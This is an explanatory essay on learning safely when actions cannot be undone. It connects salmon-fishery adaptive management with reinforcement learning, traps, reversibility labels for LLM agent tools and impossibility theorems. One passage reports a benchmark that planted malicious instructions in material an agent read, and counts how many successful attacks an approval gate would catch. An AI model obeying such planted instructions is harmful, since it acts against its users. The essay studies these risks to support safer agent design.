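# How to learn safely when some experiments cannot be undone

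## Background: learning by acting when mistakes may last

Adaptive management is a way of running a system through repeated decisions, using monitoring and explicit rival models of how the system works so that each decision informs later ones. It developed in fisheries. Suppose a salmon fishery has held steady for decades, and some biologists come to think that a larger stock would yield a larger catch. Studying the present stock more closely will not show whether they are right, because a bigger population might spread into marginal habitat or suffer from diseases that small crowding experiments never show. Walters and Holling (1990), in *Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing*, conclude that nobody can prove the larger stock more productive without trying it. Trying it means catching fewer fish for some years, possibly with no gain afterward.

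Managers of the sockeye salmon in Canada's Fraser River faced this choice. Walters (1986), in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources*, plotted the number of returning fish against the number that had spawned four years earlier, using data from 1939 to 1973. Over the observed range, returns rose more or less in proportion to spawners, and two different curves fitted the data. One was a dome, in which more spawners produce fewer offspring past some point, and the other kept rising, more and more slowly. The curves diverge only at spawning numbers for which nobody had data.

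When Walters and his colleague Ray Hilborn proposed in 1976 to let more fish through to see what would happen, some biologists objected that fishermen would protest at the smaller catch and that further research could answer the question without disturbing the fishery. Walters grants that the first objection is serious. He answers the second by arguing that local studies cannot detect effects that appear only at full scale, such as disease outbreaks on crowded spawning grounds or the return of stray fish to rivers that lost their salmon long ago. Years of waiting would leave the question unanswered, while the fishery might forgo a good deal of catch. Walters and Holling report estimates that a larger stock could be worth as much as half a billion dollars to the industry.

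### Where the method came from

Williams and Brown (2012), in *Adaptive Management*, a guide for the US Department of the Interior, trace the idea to 1957, when the fisheries scientists Beverton and Holt observed that regulations change a fishery and that regulators can get information they lacked from those changes. The method began in the late 1960s, when the ecologist C. S. Holling and Walters built computer simulations with scientists, managers and policy staff. They modelled dozens of cases, from forest insects to ski development in the Alps. By Walters's account, they kept finding processes that everyone thought decisive but hardly anyone studied, because the effects appeared only over large areas or long periods, so studying them was unlikely to lead to quick publications.

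Holling, Bazykin and colleagues published the framework in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), a book that grew out of a 1974 workshop. They did not want managers to try to eliminate all surprise, and warned that people and institutions with too little experience of it can "forget" that limits exist until it is too late. IIASA, the Austrian research institute that co-sponsored the 1978 book, reproduces this passage in *Adaptive Environmental Management*. Walters's 1986 book then developed the mathematics more fully.

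The United States has regulated duck hunting with the resulting cycle since 1995, and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) describes each part. The objective for mallards in the middle of the continent is the largest total harvest over the long term. The available actions are a few packages of hunting rules, from restrictive to liberal. Population models predict how the ducks will respond. Each year, the agency uses monitoring data from aerial surveys, leg bands and hunter questionnaires to revise the models' parameters before it chooses again. For the 2025 season, a count of 6.61 million mallards and 5.16 million ponds pointed to the liberal package, under which the agency expected hunters to take about 11% of adult males.

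Williams and Brown add a second, slower loop, in which the participants revisit the objectives, the list of actions and the models. This loop has to be slower because if the objectives and models change as often as the actions do, nobody can tell which change produced which result. Williams and Brown also acknowledge that the popularity of adaptive management is out of proportion to its documented successes, and that many who say they practise it do not. They attribute much of the failure to poor monitoring or to agencies that carry out only part of the cycle.

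Walters and Holling distinguish three ways of adapting. In trial and error, early choices are more or less haphazard, and later ones are drawn from the options that gave better results. In passive adaptive management, managers choose the action that looks best under current beliefs, typically by treating the best-fitting model as true, and learn only from what happens next. In active adaptive management, they consider several models and count the information an action would provide as part of its value. Counting that information may or may not favour a deliberate experiment.

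### One observation, two curves

Passive and active managers can both revise their beliefs with Bayes' theorem. They begin with a prior, meaning the probabilities they give to rival hypotheses before seeing new data. For the salmon, let p be the probability of the domed curve, L the likelihood of the observed return if the domed curve is right, and L′ its likelihood if the rising curve is right. After the observation the probability of the domed curve becomes

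p(new) = L × p / [L × p + L′ × (1 − p)]

A student exercise by Walters gives equations for the two curves. If S million fish spawn, the domed curve predicts that S × exp(1.96 − 0.44 S) million fish will return, and the rising curve predicts S / (0.1237 + 0.1025 S) million. The exercise multiplies either figure by a random factor to represent good and bad years, and the logarithm of that factor has a standard deviation of 0.3.

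Suppose that managers start with a probability of p = 0.5 that the domed curve is correct, and run a costly experiment by letting 3 million fish spawn. The domed curve predicts a return of 5.7 million and the rising curve 7.0 million. Four years later, 7.0 million fish come back, exactly as the rising curve predicts. But salmon numbers vary so much from year to year that this return could easily have occurred under the domed curve too, where it is 0.79 times as likely as under the rising curve. The probability that the domed curve is correct therefore falls only from 0.5 to 0.79 × 0.5 / (0.79 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5), or about 0.44.

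With 1 million spawners, the curves predict returns of 4.6 and 4.4 million, and a return of 4.5 million leaves p at 0.50. If the rising curve is true, it takes roughly thirteen observations at 3 million spawners to bring the probability of the domed curve below 5%. At 2 million, where the predictions differ by about 3%, it takes roughly five hundred. A small step beyond the familiar range may do no harm, but under these equations the managers would learn almost nothing from it in their lifetimes.

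### The same difficulty in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of future rewards. In the fishery, the state is the number of returning salmon, the action is how many to catch, and the reward is the catch.

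Exploration means taking an action whose result is uncertain, at least partly to learn from it. Theorists judge a learner by its regret, which is how much less it obtained than a reference policy, usually the best one, would have. If the domed curve is right, the best steady policy lets about 1.6 million salmon spawn and yields a catch of about 4.0 million in an ordinary year. A manager who holds the spawners at 3 million would catch about 2.7 million, a regret of 1.3 million fish for that year. Any learner that starts out ignorant will have some regret. A good one has sublinear regret, meaning that the total grows more slowly than time, so the average shortfall per step goes to zero.

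Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems, already had a name for the tension between earning and learning. Walters and Hilborn (1975), in *Adaptive Control of Fishing Systems*, found it there under the heading of "adaptive" or "dual" control. The control is dual because every action does two things: it earns something now, and it changes what the decision maker will know next time. In their formulation the manager's state includes the number of returning fish, the current estimates of the curve's parameters, and a measure of how uncertain those estimates are. Each choice of spawners moves all of these. The manager wants the action with the highest

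value = catch now + expected value of the next stock together with the next state of knowledge

and finds it by working backward from the future. Walters and Hilborn concluded that managers should in general harvest less than the best-fitting curve recommends, unless that curve shows a very productive stock, and that an experimental increase in spawners on the Fraser was worthwhile. The answer depends heavily on how much the manager cares about the future. With no discounting at all, information for the distant future outweighs any loss today; with steep discounting, as Walters and Holling note, experiments lose their point.

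Walters later found a mistake in how he and Hilborn had set up this optimisation in 1976. They had described the planner's situation only by its estimates, without separately representing what was true of the river. Such a planner acts as though changing its estimates could change the river, so it waits for a favourable estimate and then tries to become certain of it. The 1975 formulation has the same structure, so its specific harvest advice is less reliable than its account of the problem.

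Like the manager, a reinforcement learner takes actions that determine both its reward and which part of the world it gets data about. An agent that always takes the action that looks best may never discover a better one, just as a manager who keeps the river at 1 million spawners will rarely learn which curve is right.

### What an irreversible action adds

In the examples so far, the learner has always been able to recover from a mistake and use what it learned. In the sockeye experiment, if the larger stock turns out no more productive, managers lose some catch but can bring the spawning numbers down again. Walters and Holling include that recovery in the simplest version of their decision table. They set the long-term value of carrying on as before at 1.0, that of a successful experiment at 2.0 and that of a failed one at 0.5. These values are based on a simulation in which managers switch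 to the best policy once the data make clear which model is right. In a second example, where an agency tries a new policy on some of its lakes or fish populations, they explicitly assume that the effects are unlikely to last beyond a year.

Salmon managers could also run the experiment in the other direction, fishing harder to find out how few spawners can sustain the stock. They may get a very precise answer in the year the stock collapses, but by then they have no better policy to switch to. An irreversible action is one whose effect cannot be removed later without unacceptable expense or harm. The worst such actions lead into what reinforcement learning theorists call a trap, a state that permanently lowers the best result the agent can still achieve. Information is useful only if it improves later decisions. If the experiment eliminates those decisions or destroys the learner, the lesson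 may still help somebody with another river, but it is worth nothing on this one. The theory's usual guarantees also fail when traps are possible, because no learner can guarantee sublinear regret in every environment that might contain them.

Much of reinforcement learning's success comes from settings where lasting mistakes are hardly a concern. *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers trained agents of a single design on 49 Atari video games, where an agent that loses can start a new game. After millions of decisions, the agents played most of the games about as well as a professional.

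### What each field has offered the other

Chapman and colleagues connect the two fields mainly by proposing reinforcement learning as a tool for environmental managers. They argue that managers have to shrink their problems to fit the mathematics of adaptive management. On the Tallapoosa River in Alabama, where a hydropower dam alters the flow through a species-rich habitat, the formal analysis reduced the system to three states and four possible actions. In Delaware Bay, where shorebirds feed on the eggs of horseshoe crabs that people also harvest, the proposed frameworks included only two rival models. Model-free reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from experience without first choosing a model of the system, could handle far more detail and get much of its experience in simulators. They caution that most large ecological simulators still leave out many important processes, and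 that systems whose rules drift over time remain hard for both fields.

They then match the managers' difficulties with methods from reinforcement learning. For a manager afraid of wiping out a species by accident, they suggest limiting exploration to actions unlikely to reach very bad states, for instance by avoiding actions with highly uncertain outcomes. This advice is sound but incomplete, because someone has to know beforehand which actions are safe enough, and in the sockeye case the uncertain action was the one worth trying.

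Chapman and colleagues also compare active and passive management to the two phases of a typical reinforcement learning project: training, in which the agent explores, and evaluation, in which it acts on what it has learned. The comparison is loose, because a passive manager keeps updating after every season, while the agent they describe keeps its strategy fixed during evaluation.

They expect reinforcement learning to benefit in return, and name robustness, safety and conflicting objectives as things its researchers should work on. But the methods in their table come from computer science and are applied to river management. The reverse question, what designers of AI agents can learn from people who have managed fisheries and rivers this way since the 1970s, becomes pressing once an agent leaves the simulator. A software agent working on a company's live database has only one system and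 cannot start over, so its situation is more like a salmon manager's than an Atari player's.

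## Sort the actions by whether they can be undone

A software agent working on a company's live database can read a table repeatedly without harm, but if it deletes the only copy of a table, it can't undo the deletion. Whoever designs the agent's exploration has to know which actions can't be undone before the agent tries any of them. The designer needs to define a lasting mistake and then do the harder work of deciding which real actions fit the definition.

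### Safe actions, traps and quasi-traps

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines safety by the best result the agent can still achieve. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, a number just below 1, sets how much the future counts: a reward n steps away is worth γⁿ times a reward now. The best achievable value from a state s is

V(s, γ) = (1 − γ) × the largest expected sum of γⁿ × (reward at step n) under any policy

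where the factor 1 − γ keeps the value between 0 and 1. Let Q(s, a, γ) be the same quantity when the agent has to take action a first. As γ approaches 1 the distant future dominates, and Q settles to a limit, Q⁰(s, a). An action is safe in state s if no other action there has a higher Q⁰. Any other action enters a trap, or at least risks entering one. In Kosoy's example, an agent earns 1 per step for as long as it chooses action a, while a single choice of action b puts it in a state that pays 0 forever.

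Because Q⁰ is an expected value, even a one-in-a-million chance of permanent loss makes an action unsafe if some alternative avoids it. But an irreversible action can be safe. Shredding worthless papers, for example, doesn't change the best achievable result. An action that the agent can certainly undo is also safe, however long the undoing takes, because a finite delay has no effect in the limit.

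That last feature can mislead. Suppose that ordinary work earns 1 per step and a blunder stops all earnings for 100 steps, after which work resumes. The blunder is safe by the definition, yet an agent with γ = 0.99, which effectively looks about 100 steps ahead, loses 63% of its value. An agent with γ = 0.9999 loses 1%. An action that permanently cuts earnings by a tenth is a trap, and both agents lose about 10% from it, so the agent with γ = 0.99 loses more from the blunder than from the trap.

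Kosoy calls mistakes like this quasi-traps because the agent can recover from them, but so slowly or with such large losses that on a short time scale they resemble traps. The 2019 paper bounds the damage using the steepest rate at which V changes with γ, over all states and all discount factors from the agent's own up to 1. Multiplying this rate by 1 − γ gives roughly the most value that a non-fatal error can lose. In the example the steepest rate is 100, so the bound is 1% at γ = 0.9999 and 100% at γ = 0.99, where it rules out nothing. Depleting a salmon stock that needs forty years to rebuild is a quasi-trap for a manager with a ten-year plan.

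Computing Q⁰ requires a correct model of the environment, which a learner lacks. Practical schemes therefore start from what people already know about each action.

### Four classes

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, classify the actions of large language model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. They sort each action only by its effect on the outside world, which the agent may be unable to undo. Changes to what the agent knows do not affect the class, because the agent can always discard them.

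| Class | Test | Software action | Environmental action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the world | There is nothing to undo | Reading a file | Counting ducks from the air |
| Exactly undoable | A second action restores the earlier state | Creating a file, which the agent can delete | Closing a sluice gate for a minute |
| Repairable at a cost | No exact inverse exists, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee | Overfishing a stock that recovers after some lean years |
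| Not repairable | No repair exists, or its cost is prohibitive | Deleting unique data without a backup | Fishing a river's only salmon run to extinction |

The name "idempotent" for the first class is a little misleading, because an action can be idempotent in the usual sense and still change the world. For example, switching a setting on twice has the same effect as switching it on once, but the setting still changes. The distinction between undoing and compensating comes from database theory, where Garcia-Molina and Salem described it in 1987 for long transactions.

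Few outdoor experiments belong in the second class. By the time a manager reverses a change in a river's flow, the fish have moved and a season may have passed. Most environmental experiments belong in the third class, but that label means little without an estimate of what repair would take.

Zhai and colleagues tested how these classes affect an agent whose instructions change midway. The agent worked through simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as organising an event, and the user then revised the request. The main set consisted of 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, and a separate copy of the model scored the results from 1 to 5. An agent that reversed what it could and started again scored 3.93 when all its tools were harmless or exactly undoable, and 2.67 when only a quarter were. The score of an agent that knew the revised request from the start fell less, from 3.89 to 3.36. Some of the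 difference was due to restarting agents running out of steps. The researchers labelled every tool in advance, so the experiment shows how much irreversible actions lower the score of an agent with correct labels, but doesn't test whether anyone can produce such labels.

They also propose a "reversibility ratio", the share of a task's tools that fall in the first two classes. The ratio is a poor measure of risk because it ignores how often the agent uses each tool and how much harm each can do. For example, a task with nineteen read-only tools and one that deletes the customer archive has a ratio of 0.95.

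### Labelling real tools

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, attempted the labelling for 536 tools on 20 servers. The servers use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside software. Their five classes resemble the four above, with one addition:

- R0: no effect
- R1: exactly restorable
- R2: repairable at a bounded cost
- R3: recoverable only with another person's help, or with effort that nobody can bound
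- R4: irreversible

An action belongs in R1 only if the system has recorded the full earlier state, the agent's own permissions allow it to write that state back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Calls to the same tool can fall in different classes depending on their arguments, and the classifier assigns R4 to any tool it does not recognise. Of the 203 tools that affect the world, the registry puts 115 in R4 and only 31 in R1.

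The researchers drafted these labels with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. The new rating matched the draft for 75 tools and was stricter for 67. Agreement was good at the extremes, where 28 of the 34 sampled R0 tools and 30 of the 34 R4 tools kept their class. Only 17 of the 80 rated tools in between did. Sufi confirmed the draft label for one of the 31 tools marked as exactly restorable.

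The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so weighting each class by its true size would raise the overall agreement from about half to roughly three quarters. Neither figure is an error rate, because there is no independent set of correct labels and the only reviewer was a co-author. The pattern is still worrying. Telling a read from a permanent deletion seems easy, but the two sets of labels hardly agree on when an undo is complete, which is the judgement an exploration policy depends on most.

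Developers can attach their own hints to a tool, such as that it only reads data or that it may destroy data. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes for 481 tools, and 118 of the tools got a different class from the one in the registry. Ten tools classed as irreversible in the registry had read-only hints. If an agent needed approval to use any tool classed R2 or higher, relying on the hints instead of the registry would remove the approval requirement from 20 tools and add it to 41 others.

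The researchers also replayed 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and counted where their gate would have required a person's approval. In 949 runs, the benchmark had planted malicious instructions in material the agent read. The gate would have caught all 29 successful attacks that the researchers could trace to a particular action, while a plain rule requiring approval for every write would have caught 18. In the 1,209 ordinary runs, the gate would have required approval 1,904 times and the plain rule 1,895 times, so the finer classes did not reduce interruptions. The whole gain in coverage came from treating a web request as a possible leak once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list.

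Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace classes with a score between 0 and 1. A person writes down, for each tool, which other tool reverses or compensates it, how confident that judgement is, and how much the repair would lose. The score for a repairable action is

score = confidence × (1 − loss)

so that a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 give 0.81. An action that uses up a resource for good, or that reaches someone outside the system, scores 0. Before each action that would change something, the program looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse it, gives the sequence the score of its weakest step, and blocks the action if the score is below 0.80.

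They tested the gate on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, using six models and 150 attempted runs for each pairing of model and business. The average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 pairings. On airline tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B improved from 0.35 to 0.46, but the stronger Qwen3.5-27B dropped from 0.66 to 0.54. In the shop, gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The gate blocked 253 attempts there to return or exchange delivered goods, which customers often want to do.

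A further test also casts doubt on the gains. In separate runs with Qwen3-8B on the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues kept only the relation for exact inverses. No airline tool has an exact inverse, so the gate blocked nearly everything that would have changed a booking. Reward still rose by 0.087 over the ungated agent, compared with 0.080 for the full system, so a weak agent may benefit just from doing less. The gate blocked 1,745 actions, but nobody labelled which were harmful, so its rate of false vetoes is unknown. The cutoff also matters. In one set of logged airline decisions, 36.6% had at least one candidate action that passed at a cutoff of 0.80, and 17.6% did at 0.85. People chose both the scores and the cutoff by hand.

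### Earlier attempts to learn reversibility

Reinforcement learning researchers first tried to have agents learn for themselves which actions could be undone. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained one policy to do a task and another, the reset policy, to return to the start. If the reset policy's estimated chance of getting back was too low, the program cancelled the proposed action. In a toy grid, raising the required estimate from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78%. But an untrained reset policy misses some dangerous states, so the agent is least protected early in training.

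Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, trained a classifier to guess which of two observations came first. If one event always precedes another, the step between them is probably irreversible. An agent that used this estimate to reject actions learned to cross a small simulated garden without trampling any grass. However, the classifier had been trained on records of an agent that moved at random and did trample grass. The estimate also depends on the behavior of the agent that produced the data, so a reversible step can look irreversible if that agent never tried to go back. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) likewise trained a classifier to detect irreversible states.

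*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) uses a simpler estimate, based on how often the agent was observed to return to a state within K steps. The paper reports over 99.8% fewer falls in a toy world with a cliff. Most of that improvement comes from rolling the agent back to where it was before a bad move, which may not be possible outside a simulator. The basic drawback of these methods for an agent working with real systems is that somebody has to suffer irreversible outcomes to provide the training data.

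### Where the labels go wrong

Whether an action can be undone depends on the circumstances, including the software and the agent's permissions. Waghmare and Sufi closed tabs that contained unsaved text in particular versions of Chromium, Firefox and Safari, then reopened them. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. If only an administrator can restore a backup, an agent that cannot reach the administrator cannot undo its changes.

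Undoing an action can also erase work that other people have done since. When the researchers restored a saved copy of a file after a colleague had edited another paragraph, they erased the colleague's edit in all four trials. A merge that removed only the agent's change preserved the colleague's edit. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added to it. The database then matched its state before the agent started, so a check that compared only those two states would have passed.

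Whether an action counts as reversible can depend on how much time is allowed for undoing it. Grinsztajn and colleagues define the degree of reversibility "within K steps" as the highest probability, under any policy, of returning to the original state in that many steps. In one position of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, undoing a push against a wall takes at least 17 moves, so the push is irreversible for K = 10 and reversible for K = 20. Time limits also matter outside puzzles. A deleted file can be restored from a backup only until the backup expires, and a cleared forest may take two centuries to grow back. Each action's label should therefore include the time allowed for undoing it.

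The classification should also record who bears the loss. Zhai and colleagues count an action as repairable if the result is acceptable under the user's revised request, and Kosoy's definition counts only what the reward measures. A refund may settle a cancelled booking for the airline while the passenger misses a funeral. On the Fraser River, the people who give up catch during an experiment may have left the fishery before anyone benefits from a larger stock.

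The schemes disagree about disclosure. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as repairable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery to outsiders in R4, and POLAR scores it 0. The right label depends on what is sent. A correction fixes a wrong meeting time, and a company can replace a leaked password, though not always before someone has used it, but nobody can make a stranger forget a medical record. An agent that cannot tell which kind of content it is sending should default to the stricter label.

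Sorting actions one at a time also misses their combined effects. Reading a private file changes nothing, and opening a web page usually changes nothing, but an agent that opens a page with the file's contents in the address has published them. Small chances of failure also accumulate. If an agent can undo each of twenty steps with an independent probability of 0.95, it can undo all twenty with a probability of only 0.36, while a score based on the weakest step would still be 0.95. Similarly, a lake can absorb many small additions of nutrients before one more tips it into a lasting polluted state.

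Finally, a documented undo may not work. The version-control program Git has a documented command for withdrawing a commit, which is a saved set of changes. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, the command worked after an ordinary commit, but after a commit that completed a merge of two lines of work, it failed to restore the record that a merge was under way. In a database, the standard rollback command did nothing because the tool had already made its update final before returning control to the agent. Restoring the old values worked only because the researchers had saved them beforehand. An undo button can also appear to reverse more than it does. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a system for agents that operate screens, with a rollback window that marks the effects it cannot automatically repair. A designer can also test each undo on a copy of the system, using the agent's own permissions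 and having someone else make edits between the action and the undo, and treat the action as irreversible until its undo passes.

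## Check whether the problem can be learned safely at all

An agent that knows which of its actions are irreversible still has to decide when to take them. If it refused every irreversible action, such as sending a payment, it would be of little use. To choose well, it has to find out what an action will lead to before taking it, and in some problems no policy makes that possible. A designer should check for this first, because a better exploration policy will not help. The designer has to change the problem itself, for instance by giving the agent more information.

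### Two buttons

An agent can press one of two buttons. One gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and the other gives 0 forever. The agent can't tell which is which, and its first press is final. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk it.

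A short proof shows that every policy can do badly here. Let X be the environment in which A is the good button and Y the one in which B is. Let T be the horizon, the number of steps over which the agent collects rewards. In both environments the best policy presses the good button at once and earns T. Until the first press the two environments look exactly alike, so any given policy behaves the same way in both. Let a be the probability that its first press is A, and b the probability that its first press is B. The agent may also never press, so a + b is at most 1. If waiting pays nothing, the policy earns at most aT in X and at most bT in Y. Therefore

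regret in X ≥ (1 − a)T

regret in Y ≥ (1 − b)T

sum of the two ≥ (2 − a − b)T ≥ T

The expected regrets in X and Y add up to at least T, so at least one of them must be T/2 or more. Tossing a coin gives exactly T/2 in both environments, while always pressing A gives 0 in X and T in Y. Since the worst-case regret of every strategy grows at least in proportion to T, no strategy can guarantee sublinear regret in both environments.

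Even given this proof, the agent may be able to limit its losses. Suppose it can leave the panel alone and earn 0.9 per step. Its regret is then 0.1T in both environments. That is still linear in T, but giving up a tenth of the reward is much better than an even chance of losing all of it.

The result also depends on what the policy used for comparison can know. Suppose that a fair coin inside the machine decides, after the press, which button was the good one. There is now only one environment, and no policy has an expected reward above T/2 in it. An agent that presses at random therefore has no regret, although its expected reward is the same as before. Regret counts only the losses that a better-informed policy would have avoided, so a designer has to separate what someone could find out from what is due to chance.

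### How the usual guarantees avoid the problem

A class of environments is called learnable if some family of policies, one for each discount factor γ, does nearly as well as possible in every environment of the class as γ approaches 1. The two-button class fails this test. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives examples of classes that pass. One is the class of "bandits", in which each observation depends only on the current action. Another is the class of environments with finitely many states in which the agent can get from any state to any other. In both, an agent with a long enough future can explore and still do nearly as well as possible, because a short run of mistakes loses only a small share of its total reward.

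Where traps might exist, theorists have mostly either assumed them away or divided time into episodes. In some episodic setups, the environment returns to its starting state after each episode, as an Atari game does. In others, the theorist compares the agent in each episode only with the best policy from the state where the previous episode ended. Under that rule, falling into a trap in one episode doesn't count against the agent in later ones, since the best policy would be stuck there too. Kosoy points out that algorithms built to achieve sublinear regret over broad enough classes eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random.

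Under a common rule, the agent takes a random action 1% of the time. If one of the ten actions available in a state leads into a trap, the agent picks it by chance on one in a thousand visits to that state. The agent has a 37% chance of having avoided the trap after 1,000 visits and a 0.7% chance after 5,000.

Reducing exploration over time helps only if it is done quickly. If the chance of picking the fatal action on visit n is 1/n, counting from the second visit, the agent is certain to pick it eventually. If the chance is 1/n², the agent has a 50% chance of never picking it. But at that rate, it would pick any given untested action at random less than once on average, even over an unlimited number of visits, so it could easily miss good actions.

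### Agents that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even a weaker guarantee, asymptotic optimality, is dangerous if it has to hold in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of some class, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could still obtain. Past losses do not count, so an agent stuck in a trap qualifies.

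Their theorem applies to any event, including the agent's destruction. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning roughly that the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities to bring it about. They call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer destroy itself, because an advanced agent in the real world that couldn't do so would have lost many ordinary abilities. They compare this to mental hospitals, where staff know that a pen gives a patient the capacity for self-destruction.

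The proof starts from a plan that the agent has endless opportunities to carry out, such as jumping off a roof. If the agent carries out the plan only n times, some computable environment matches everything it has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after attempt n + 1. The guarantee covers that environment too, so the agent has to try again. The same reasoning applies to every computable plan, so the agent tries each one infinitely often. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.

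The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment yields nearly maximal reward forever. An agent that found one could stop exploring. The theorem's conclusion also holds for the existing asymptotically optimal agents without this assumption. A slightly weaker form of the theorem holds for agents that approach the optimum only on average over time.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that safe exploration researchers need a different goal. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous.

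The theorem gives no timescale. Also, "incapacitated" includes some outcomes a designer would welcome. For example, if an administrator permanently withdraws an agent's permission to delete tables, deletion becomes inaccessible, but the agent can still try everything else. A designer who wants asymptotic optimality should therefore make the fatal actions inaccessible first.

The alternative is to give up the guarantee. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler Bayesian agent that has a discount factor of 0.9. A familiar action always pays 0.5. A second action pays 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the second action will never pay and 1/4 that it already does. Trying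 it once at the start is worthwhile because this raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never pay is 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent reasonably keeps to the familiar action, though the second may be much better.

### What has to be true instead

Plaut and colleagues sort earlier guarantees by the assumption that makes them possible. Most assume that the agent can make up for any error by performing well enough later. This group includes guarantees that rely on resets or mutually reachable states, as well as asymptotic optimality, because it ignores damage already done. Plaut and colleagues object that a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterward. A smaller body of work gives the agent prior knowledge, such as an exact list of catastrophic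 actions or a policy known to be safe. The rarest approach, which Plaut and colleagues take, lets the agent ask a mentor for help.

A mentor is also a source of prior knowledge. Kosoy argues that nobody can overcome the two-button problem without some knowledge of the environment, and that for any task a person can do, somebody already has that knowledge. The difficulty is getting it into the agent, either as a formal specification or through a person who helps while the agent works. If the designer cannot make errors recoverable, somebody has to know what each button does, because a mentor who doesn't know can only guess.

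Knowledge of this kind can be indirect. Suppose the panel has a hatch, and the agent can open it and read the wiring diagram without pressing anything. Every environment in the class still contains a trap, but the class is now learnable. More generally, an agent can begin with the actions that are safe under all of its hypotheses. What it observes may rule out some hypotheses, and more actions may then be safe under all those that remain. Whether this process ever reaches the useful actions depends on the prior.

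Deciding whether an agent can learn safely, given a list of hypotheses, is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, which most theorists doubt, no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. A corridor of rooms shows why. Each room has two doors, the agent cannot go back, and the two-button panel is in the last room. Under one hypothesis, button A is good and a warning lamp stays dark. Under each of the others, button B is good and the lamp lights if the agent goes through any door on a list specific to that hypothesis.

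A route is safe if it uses at least one door from every list, because if the lamp is still dark at the end, A must be good. On any other route, the agent may reach the panel still unable to tell A's hypothesis from one of B's, which is the problem it started with. Finding a safe route means choosing one door per room so that every list contains a chosen door. This is the satisfiability problem of logic, the standard example of a problem with no known efficient solution.

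Kosoy notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that once traps are possible, even approximating the policy with the highest expected reward under a prior is NP-hard, including when there are only a small number of deterministic hypotheses. These results concern the worst case. A designer with a dozen tools and three or four hypotheses can often check them by hand, and should do so before assuming that a clever agent will solve the problem.

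### Whether the world gives warning of its traps

How much this matters in practice depends on how often agents face choices like the one between two unlabelled buttons, and theorists disagree about that. Optimists suggest that a learner can usually understand a trap before reaching it. Evolution explored by trial and error for billions of years without producing a gene that destroyed all life, which suggests that such a simple process rarely causes that much damage. Humanity then built on what evolution had achieved, and each person builds on what humanity knows.

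The hope is that the world has layers, each fairly safe to explore for a learner that has studied the one before. Suppose a crude learner has at most a one-in-a-million chance of falling into a trap at each step. It can explore for 10,000 steps with a risk of at most about 1%, and a more powerful learner can then start from what it found. People have learned enough in this way to know, without starting a nuclear war, that one would be terrible.

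Sceptics answer that most species have gone extinct, and that an outcome in which 99% of people die would be a catastrophe even if the survivors eventually rebuilt. The record is also biased, since nobody would be left to observe a planet on which evolution had destroyed everything. Avoiding nuclear war takes constant thought, and we cannot experiment with deterrence. Sceptics also worry that some learning algorithms would act on unlikely hypotheses. A posterior-sampling agent repeatedly picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts as if it were true. If it gave a 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be beneficial, it would have a 5% chance of starting one each time it sampled.

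Both sides cite chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. Sceptics say the case shows that escaping a trap can take scientific and political knowledge that no one could acquire alone in a lifetime. Optimists reply that people accumulate such knowledge over generations, as the layered picture predicts. But they concede that CFCs gave no small group the power to destroy humanity, and that governments acted only after some of the damage was visible. The case is therefore weak evidence about dangers that people must handle correctly the first time.

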